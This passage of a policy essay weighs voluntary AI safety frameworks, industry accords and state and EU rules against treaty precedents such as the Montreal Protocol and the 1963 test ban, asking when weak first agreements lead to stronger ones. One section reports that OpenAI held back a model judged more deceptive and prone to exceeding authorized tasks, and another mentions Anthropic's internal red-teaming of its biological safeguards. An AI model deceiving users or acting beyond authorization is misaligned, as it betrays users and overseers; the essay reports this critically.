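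Anthropic appears most often partly because it publishes a detailed log of its changes. It also added an exception for competitors in 2024, before the other two. Its May 2025 change came in the same month that it first had to apply the standard, so the timing looks convenient even if the reason is sound.

Some revisions made the frameworks stricter. In 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the severe risks its framework tracks, although OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list and left it to other policies. The reviewers for the summer 2026 index still concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

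Anthropic (2026) explained its February rewrite. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be blurred. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had moved slowly. The company also thought it might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone, since a report by the research organization RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

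The argument about rivals matches the "free rider" excuse in Lamb and colleagues' catalogue of excuses for climate delay. It may still be correct. If one of five equally advanced developers pauses and the others carry on, a dangerous model arrives almost as soon, and the company that paused has less influence over it. But all five can make this argument, and if they all accept it, nobody ever pauses. The argument does support pressing for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less to get such rules than its own reasoning implies it should.

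The rewrite at first alarmed Williams and Freund, but they came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. The two had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without publishing similar reports, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own conduct.

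Critics also objected to how Anthropic had presented the old promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of that piece replied that the company could have written that the promise was conditional, and that employees had never described it that way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, for breaking the promise openly rather than in secret just before a release. That credit seems fair, but for more than two years the company was known for a stricter promise than it was prepared to keep.

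### A threshold reached in November 2026

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Gains in this field multiply, so doubling the rate more than doubles the gain. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double the rate brings as much progress as two normal years, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

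On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. There is a good case for relying on a forecast, since the company had admitted a week earlier that it once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the filing didn't say which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and the company had withheld some of its forecasts from METR's published assessment.

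The decision was also close on the older evidence. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who worked on the question leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Anthropic had planned several steps for this point, including ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports that outsiders would review. It had already finished one of them by October, when Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced that its own system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards had met its goal almost three months early.

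None of these steps is a pause. Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its rivals with equally capable models can make such an argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither applies in a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The policy it replaced in February set a requirement at an earlier stage. Once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic would have had to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

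According to the filing, Anthropic was evaluating the implications and would report further. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Financial journalists noticed anyway. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its president, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic's published version list shows no change to the policy by 2 December.

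Williams and Freund had described one advantage of weaker consequences. When crossing a threshold meant expensive safeguards or a pause, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that it had crossed. Nine months after removing most of those requirements, it announced a crossing based on expectation alone, in a legal document, just before selling shares. In July, it had even made the definition a little harder to meet. The announcement is therefore probably honest, but much less useful than the original policy implied, because it doesn't require the company to stop.

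### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI gave a clearer example of restraint in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

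Delaying a leading model in a close race costs money, and OpenAI couldn't be sure how long the repair would take. The delay is therefore better evidence than any published score that the company's standards affect its decisions. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Self-interest may explain part of the decision, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The company was also under scrutiny over earlier incidents.

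Anthropic's use of its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 should be judged the same way. It applied them while still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, and it says the policy led it to develop better ways of blocking dangerous answers. But it also says the burden was reasonable. Both companies have therefore accepted moderate burdens for safety, and neither example shows what the company would do if a safeguard meant losing its place among the leaders for a year.

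### Another pledge at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The requirement for outside auditors and board oversight is more specific than much of the 2023 text, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

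The signatories disagreed about what they had signed, as ministers did after rescuing the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, which Basu reads as a claim that the job was done. If every company hired an auditor who checked only the controls that the company had chosen, they could all keep their word and a serious danger could still remain. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide how much oversight they get. The accord looks like a shadow solution as Sacks describes it, but Amodei openly treats it as an incomplete first step.

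ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, dismissed the accord because self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure". By contrast, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes another voluntary document, which the White House and leading companies released as a path towards an industry standard, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

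Industry objections may have weakened a US rule on reviewing AI models. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order that would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports a consultant's account that he put off signing after industry figures, including Sacks, objected. The order he signed in June allowed 30 days. This change went in the direction the objectors wanted, though a shorter review may be a reasonable compromise if evaluators can finish in a month.

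### Laws that hold companies to their own words

The strongest American rules come from states. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks.

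California's SB 53 is much better at exposing broken promises than at preventing weak ones. It requires a company to follow its own safety framework, but the company decides what the framework promises and may change it by publishing the new version and explaining why. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so it could drop its voluntary promise to pause without the state's approval.

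The European Union has gone further, with legal duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and a code of practice that explains how to meet them. In July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay leaves some people without protection for more than a year. But because these duties mostly cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, postponing them is little evidence of how seriously Europe takes existential risk.

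Federal proposals could remove some of the state rules. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarizes a White House plan to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would override some state laws, require no licence for evaluators, and let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

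This is awkward for a company that dropped its pause mainly because there were no rules for everyone. A court test of imminent danger would be a poor way to slow research whose risks build up over several generations of models. In November, though, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has already let such evaluators in voluntarily, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it will not slow down on its own. The bill Anthropic eventually supports will be better evidence of its intentions than either document.

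OpenAI has also published a blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that its most important requirements, such as outside audits and tests for severe risks, depend on preparations that the blueprint doesn't mention. Such a law could look demanding but be impossible to apply at first. As with Anthropic, it is unclear whether OpenAI would support the missing parts once somebody drafted them.

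### Whether pledges helped or delayed the law

Anthropic argues that voluntary frameworks helped shape the laws in California, New York and Europe. It has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund agree, and the laws do require the kind of document that companies were already writing. Legislators could point to existing frameworks when companies objected that the task was impossible. But a law modelled on what companies already do will probably require little more of them.

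Critics think pledges give governments an excuse to wait. The 2023 commitments are weak evidence for this, because President Biden followed them within months with an executive order that placed binding reporting duties on developers. The next president revoked the order, while the voluntary commitments stayed in place. The 2026 accord fits the criticism better. Basu describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and the accord mentions laws only as something that may eventually make sense.

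Pledges seem to have had opposite effects depending on what governments already wanted. Californian and European legislators who intended to regulate found useful material in them, while the Trump administration, which was reluctant to regulate, found a substitute for regulation. Nobody knows whether Congress would have acted without the accord, since it had passed no comprehensive AI safety law before then either.

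### Agreements between governments

International promises are at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. Common principles could make national laws easier to coordinate. But Britain could require incident reports from companies operating there without waiting for the rest of the G20, so the benefits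 of coordination would not easily justify a long delay.

The United States and China have put less in writing. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

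The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included it. Leaders sometimes agree privately on things they can't yet sign, and the incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. But a military could claim to have a human involved if an officer approved hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice. Without a text, neither government has to say whether that would break the agreement.

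## Whether weak first agreements lead to stronger ones

Dario Amodei called the White House accord on AI only "a start", which is the most common defence of a weak agreement. Supporters defended Kyoto and Paris the same way. Gardiner quotes the coral reef scientist Nancy Knowlton, who granted that Paris didn't go far enough but thought this missed the point, because later efforts could be more ambitious. If she is right, critics of weak agreements as shadow solutions may be opposing the only available route to strong ones.

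### The two arguments

The stepping-stone argument needs four premises:

1. Governments can get a weak agreement now but not a strong one.
2. The weak agreement builds trust between governments, information about the danger, and groups that want stricter rules.
3. These gains lead governments to accept stricter rules in time to matter.
4. The weak agreement doesn't block a better route.

Defenders often argue for the first premise and assume the others. The foreign policy scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, for example, wrote that the Paris approach was the only one that could work. Even if it was the only possible agreement in 2015, stricter ones need not follow. Keohane and Oppenheimer were more careful. They thought Paris accomplished little by itself but made further progress possible where it had been blocked, and that citizens in many countries would have to organize and push for that progress.

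Critics reply that a weak agreement relieves the pressure to act, because voters think somebody has dealt with the danger. They add that it entrenches weak rules, as officials and companies plan around them, and that it uses up time. Gardiner makes all three criticisms of the Paris Agreement. He says it wasted years and political attention, and set up mechanisms and norms that governments will now have to undo.

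Both arguments can be partly true of the same treaty, so much depends on whether it brings strong rules closer or delays them. Suppose a strong treaty would arrive in ten years and then prevent 10 units of harm a year. A weak treaty signed today prevents 1 unit a year, or 10 units over those ten years. Each year of delay to the strong treaty allows 9 more units of harm, so a two-year delay makes signing the weak treaty worse than not signing it. If the weak treaty instead brings the strong one forward by two years, signing it prevents 28 more units of harm than not signing it. A first treaty half as effective as the strong one could delay it by almost ten years and still do more good than harm.

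These invented numbers are based on the assumption that a strong treaty would come eventually. If it never would, the weak one has only benefits. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen without the weak treaty, and past treaties are the best evidence available.

### How the Montreal Protocol grew

Defenders of weak first agreements most often cite the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories, could drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments agreed only to cooperate on research. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

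The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), it required developed countries to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1998, and to freeze three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The original *Montreal Protocol* let a two-thirds majority of members cancel the 50 per cent limit. Instead, at Copenhagen in 1992, members agreed that developed countries would phase out the five CFCs by the end of 1995, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010.

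Dutch and American researchers estimated how much this tightening mattered for skin cancer.

| Rules | Expected rate of skin cancer |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | Four times the current rate by 2100 |
| The terms of 1987 | Twice the current rate by 2100 |
| The terms of 1992 | About 10 per cent above the current rate at its peak, around 2060 |

The first agreement would therefore have been a poor place to stop. Several features helped governments go further.

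The Montreal Protocol grew stronger partly through its adjustment procedure, which let members vote to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covered. The new limits bound every member six months later, without ratification. Adding a new chemical took an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen amendment. If moving up a deadline had also required ratification, the phase-out would probably have been much slower.

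Members also restricted trade with outsiders. They stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later banned imports of non-members' refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. They threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs too, such as electronics. South Korea was expanding its own CFC production and could probably have supplied itself, but in 1989 it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics. It joined in 1992. Members never carried out the threat, because no test could detect CFCs in a finished circuit board.

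Trade restrictions weren't enough to bring in poorer countries. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990, and India and China had made clear they would not join without adequate help. That year, richer members agreed to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals, through a fund whose budgets for 1991–1999 came to about $1.3 billion. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer countries to trade with, so each new member gave those remaining another reason to join.

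Substitutes also turned out to be cheaper than almost anyone expected. American industries had all argued that no acceptable alternatives existed. DuPont, the largest American producer, said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives within five years if it had the right incentives. The treaty then helped provide them. Some factories found they could do without the chemicals. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year.

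The results have lasted. Wang (2026), in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades. In 2016 governments extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. But the treaty still doesn't count CFCs that factories use up in making other chemicals. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising emissions from these uses, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

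The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a weak first agreement can grow, but only its targets were weak. From the start, it included a quick way to tighten them and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A critic in 1988 who looked only at the 50 per cent limit would have missed its most important provisions. Neither Kyoto nor Paris restricts trade with outsiders, and Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that tightening Kyoto's limits would not have helped unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance.

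Montreal's trade penalty would be hard to copy for the climate. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work there may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers separate but linked agreements on individual gases, which is roughly what governments did for hydrofluorocarbons. Giving up CFCs was also much easier than giving up fossil fuels, and the people who paid for it could expect less skin cancer themselves. DeSombre, who used the ozone treaties as a precedent for Kyoto, also calls the Montreal experience "remarkably particular" in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*.

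### The test ban that moved testing underground

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a much less encouraging example. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban all tests, but couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to check for secret underground explosions, so they left underground tests out. In the preamble they promised to keep negotiating until all testing ended.

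After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom continued testing underground, where most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place. Governments did not conclude a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it is still not in force.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced public pressure to end nuclear testing by solving the part of the problem that people could see. Parents had protested because radioactive fallout was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and much of the protest stopped once the fallout from American and Soviet tests ended. The treaty also strengthened supporters of testing. To win over the military chiefs and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, which gave the weapons laboratories decades of work and a reason to oppose a full ban.

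The treaty was still worth signing. It protected a great many people from fallout, and the dispute over inspections suggests that a full ban wasn't possible that summer. Kennedy also told Americans plainly that the treaty would not eliminate the danger of war, so he didn't present it as a shadow solution. But anyone who expected it to lead quickly to a full ban was wrong, because it didn't make underground testing more expensive and the governments doing that testing wanted to continue.

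### When everyone keeps an easy promise

A first agreement can also seem to build trust when it has only avoided anything difficult. In the early 1990s, several political scientists and international lawyers noticed that countries nearly always keep their treaties and are rarely punished when they don't. They concluded that most violations come from vague wording, lack of money or expertise, or events outside a government's control, and that clearer rules, technical help and openness would therefore work better than penalties. On this view, which critics call the managerial school, a treaty without penalties is a sound basis for a more ambitious one.

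A high rate of compliance with treaties may show only that governments avoided the hard ones. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has done any harm. She counts the wrong notes at 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as governments may choose treaties that are easy to comply with.

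Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut them, but each gains more by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if a country that cheats loses the treaty's benefits for two periods. A cut of about 37 per cent will hold only if the punishment lasts for ever, and no punishment of this kind can sustain a deeper cut.

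The history of oil tankers fits this well. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the limit. Governments then required owners to fit separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Ports could now detain any ship without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance was nearly perfect. World trade rules developed similarly. As governments agreed to cut trade barriers further in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a country that lost a dispute to block retaliation.

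Downs and colleagues concede that the treaties that cut American and Soviet arsenals at the end of the Cold War look deep and had no formal penalties, though the Soviet Union might not have kept them had it survived. They also accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. This second point supports the stepping-stone argument, because a modest treaty can speed up such changes, as the Montreal Protocol did with substitutes for CFCs.

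They were less convincing about Montreal, which they called shallow, citing economists who thought it had mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make. That may be true of the 1987 terms, but by the time their paper appeared, the agreement required developed countries to end production of most CFCs. Montreal's trade restrictions support their wider claim that deep cooperation needs penalties, but its history also shows that a shallow agreement can become deeper.

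Governments can combine help and punishment, as the Montreal Protocol did with money for poorer members and trade bans for outsiders. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, conclude that compliance improves more when regulators appeal both to countries' interests and to their sense of what is appropriate.

A weak treaty may still help, but compliance with it is not evidence that it has, because complying was easy. Kyoto's perfect compliance record, for example, is little evidence of whether its members would have kept a demanding promise. Downs and colleagues also raise the possibility that it would be better to begin with only the countries willing to accept and enforce strict rules. They don't know whether governments have to choose between a small, deep agreement and a large, shallow one, but anyone defending a weak treaty as "the only approach that could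 work" would have to show that a smaller group could not have done more.

### Do small measures reduce support for large ones?

Psychologists and economists have tested the claim that small measures relieve pressure, mostly by studying individuals rather than governments. In six experiments published in 2019, three behavioural scientists asked people about a carbon tax and a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. The nudge would cost people almost nothing but reduce emissions much less than the tax. The table shows the share who supported the tax in four of the experiments.

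| Participants and question | Without the nudge | With the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people: tax described neutrally | 72% | 63% |
| The same survey: tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people: tax described as painful | 45% | 26% |
| The same survey: a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school, half of them asked about pensions instead | 76% | 59% |

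In the last row, everyone considered both policies, and the researchers changed only which came first. The two differences in the survey of 800 people were too small to rule out chance, but all the results with the green nudge are in the same direction. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies. They seem to have hoped that the painless green nudge would be enough.

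The last experiment tested a remedy. When people heard about the nudge first, 60 per cent supported the tax. When the researchers also explained how little the nudge would achieve, 72 per cent supported the tax, and support for the nudge hardly changed. This suggests that a small measure does less damage if its promoters admit that it is small.

Kubota (2017), in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*, describes a larger experiment by Seth Werfel. He surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when the government was urging everyone to save electricity. The half who first ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher carbon tax. A checklist with only one very easy step had no effect, which fits Werfel's explanation that people object to a tax once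 they feel they have done enough. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar effect among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Reading about the importance of individual action made them less supportive of climate policy for farming.

Other research gives much less cause for concern. In *Moderating spillover*, thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs fell on individuals rather than industry. *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* followed 2,778 Australians from 2021 to 2024. People who did more for the climate in their own lives also supported climate policy more strongly in the same year, probably in part because people who care about the climate do both. But the study found little sign that a change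 in someone's personal efforts was followed by a change in their support for policy, in either direction.

The Australian result counts against both arguments, because small steps didn't make people complacent or lead them to support larger ones. The experiments measured answers given minutes after a prompt, while the Australian survey measured changes from year to year, so the effect found in the experiments may be real but short-lived. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal, which would cost governments very little to try.

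None of this research tested a treaty. The nudge experiments come closest, because people chose between two public policies and many of the policy graduates had influenced real policies. But their choices were hypothetical, and nobody lobbied them. Fuel companies and weapons laboratories can oppose a stronger agreement without feeling that they have already done enough. The experiments make it plausible that a weak agreement reduces some of the pressure on governments for a while, but they can't show that it delays a strong one.

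### First steps after thirty years

Gardiner's answer to defenders of the Paris Agreement relies more on how long climate talks have gone on than on psychology. After thirty years, he says, nobody can keep defending everything as a first step while putting off the hardest tasks. He also sees "no good reason to believe that first steps must be weak", or that weak ones work especially well.

The record of the climate talks supports him on the first point. In 2008 Yvo de Boer, then head of the UN climate secretariat, admitted that Kyoto had not reduced emissions but praised its "fabulous architecture", which he said governments could build on at Copenhagen. But the Copenhagen talks failed, and in Paris governments gave up binding national targets. Members of the Montreal Protocol took five years to go from a 50 percent cut to a phase-out, while the climate process has had more than thirty years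 to strengthen its commitments.

Thirty years is long enough to judge claims about the process, but it doesn't prove that a stronger first agreement was possible. Fossil fuels still provide over 80 per cent of the world's energy, so replacing them is much harder for governments than replacing CFCs was. Defenders can also say that the Paris Agreement is only eleven years old. That reply would be stronger if they said by what date they expect tighter plans, and what they would conclude if none had appeared by then.

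### When each argument holds

A weak first agreement is most likely to grow stronger if members can tighten it without starting again, staying outside it is expensive, and someone will profit from stricter rules. DuPont could profit from limits on CFCs by selling substitutes, but weapons laboratories had nothing to sell in place of nuclear tests. Leaders can make a stronger agreement more likely by saying openly how much of the danger remains, since people who know that a measure is small seem more willing to support a larger one.

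The critics are more likely to be right if the agreement removes the harm that voters notice and leaves the rest to fall on people who can't protest, or if it gives a powerful group a stake in what it still permits, as the 1963 treaty did with underground testing. Intergenerational buck-passing makes both conditions more likely, because the visible harm tends to be the part that falls on the living.

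How quickly a weak agreement is strengthened also matters. The ozone treaty went from a half cut to a phase-out in five years, which was very fast for a treaty, and the ozone layer could recover from the delay. The first White House commitments on AI are less than four years old, and the systems they covered are long out of date. Where one disaster could be permanent, a strong agreement has to be in place before it happens, so a government that calls a weak agreement a first step should be able to say when it expects a stronger one.

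## How to tell a genuine commitment from a shadow solution

A government that calls a weak agreement a first step may mean it or may be buying time, and its leaders will say much the same things at the signing either way. Better evidence comes from the terms of the agreement, what the signatories had already planned to do, and what they do once keeping their word conflicts with their other interests.

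A genuine commitment must be both credible and proportionate to the danger. Gardiner's four criteria for a climate treaty cover both requirements, while the signs below mostly concern credibility. A treaty that requires only small emissions cuts could have inspectors, fines and a large staff and still be a shadow solution, because the cuts would be too small for the danger.

### Nine signs and how to fake them

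The first seven signs are visible when the parties sign. The last two appear later.

| Sign | Why it helps | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the signatory | Leaders who want only applause avoid paying for it | Count money that an earlier budget had already promised |
| Departure from existing plans | Promising what will happen anyway costs nothing | Publish a gloomy forecast first, so that the old plan looks like progress |
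| Near-term milestones | The leaders who sign can fail while still in office | Make the milestone a document rather than a result |
| Budget and staff | Someone has to do the work | Rename an existing office |
| Independent verification | People who plan to do little don't want inspectors | Choose the inspector, or show him only the paperwork |
| Consequences for breach | Breaking the promise becomes more expensive | Adopt penalties that nobody will impose |
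| Barriers to exit | Signatories can't simply leave when the terms begin to hurt | Keep the right to rewrite the terms |
| Terms survive when they bind | Keeping a promise proves little until it is costly | Redefine the threshold just before reaching it |
| Signatories admit missed targets | Admitting failure is embarrassing | Replace the target with a later one before it falls due |

How far a commitment departs from existing plans, which Downs and colleagues call a treaty's depth, is probably the most informative of these signs and the hardest to measure. If a country's emissions will fall from 100 units to 80 anyway because its coal plants are wearing out, officials can first publish a forecast of 95, making a promise to reach 80 look like a cut of 15. Critics should therefore look for forecasts the government made before negotiations began.

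Distant promises are popular partly because today's leaders won't have to keep them. An LSE article describes a study by the school's researchers of more than 550 companies. It found that 56 per cent fell short of the Paris goals when judged by their plans for 2050, and about three-quarters did when judged by their plans for 2027–28 or 2035.

Barriers to exit matter even when everyone is sincere. A government can sincerely promise in 2026 to close its coal plants in 2030, then prefer to keep them open when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. *The enduring credibility challenge of long-term global environmental policy* (2026), a review of research on long-term policy, treats it as a central problem. The usual remedy is a commitment device. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, quotes the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who defined these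 devices as arrangements that make changing the rules "a difficult and time-consuming process". A good device makes the rules hard to weaken while keeping them easy to tighten.

None of the signs is decisive alone. For example, a sincere government may have to leave out penalties because its legislature would reject them. Who signs the commitment also matters. An earlier LSE framework for judging climate pledges lists eight sources of credibility, including capable public bodies, a record of keeping past commitments and no history of reversing policy.

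### When the promises fall due

A company can weaken a promise without withdrawing it. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) examined the climate targets of the world's 50 largest listed companies and found that more had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them. Companies that weakened their targets lowered interim milestones, left out some of their emissions, or began calling a target an aspiration. Most of these changes came after 2024, particularly among financial institutions and oil and gas companies.

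A change to a commitment can be reasonable if the company has learned something. It is more suspicious if the company already knew the reason when it made the promise, but found it persuasive only once the promise became hard to keep.

The best evidence on whether companies admit missing their targets comes from Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*. They followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. By their count, 633 met the target, 88 missed it, and 320 stopped mentioning it without disclosing the result. Finland's national airline, Finnair, was one of the 320. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), its 2020 financial statements left out the old target and gave new ones for 2025 and 2045.

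A vanished target isn't proof of failure. Where the researchers could work out the result from published emissions, 63 per cent of the companies with vanished targets would have missed them. Some of the others may have replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 per cent happened in 2020.

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that openly missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had admitted them. Companies had gained better press and higher environmental ratings when they announced their targets, but the researchers found no significant penalty for missing them. But shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz did roughly 4 to 6 per cent worse than expected over about two weeks after headlines about their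 failures. Two cases are too few to show that the headlines were responsible, but they give other companies a reason to keep quiet. An admission is good evidence of honesty partly because it is risky, but if critics attack only the companies that admit failure, fewer companies will admit it.

### Self-deception or honest disagreement

An institution can disagree with its critics without deceiving itself. One test is whether it holds welcome and unwelcome evidence to the same standard. Suppose a ministry accepts a study of 40 workers that finds a chemical safe, then rejects a study of 400 that finds it harmful, saying the sample is too small. It has held the unwelcome result to a stricter standard. If it instead rejects the larger study because the researchers measured exposure badly, and would have rejected it whatever the result, it may be right.

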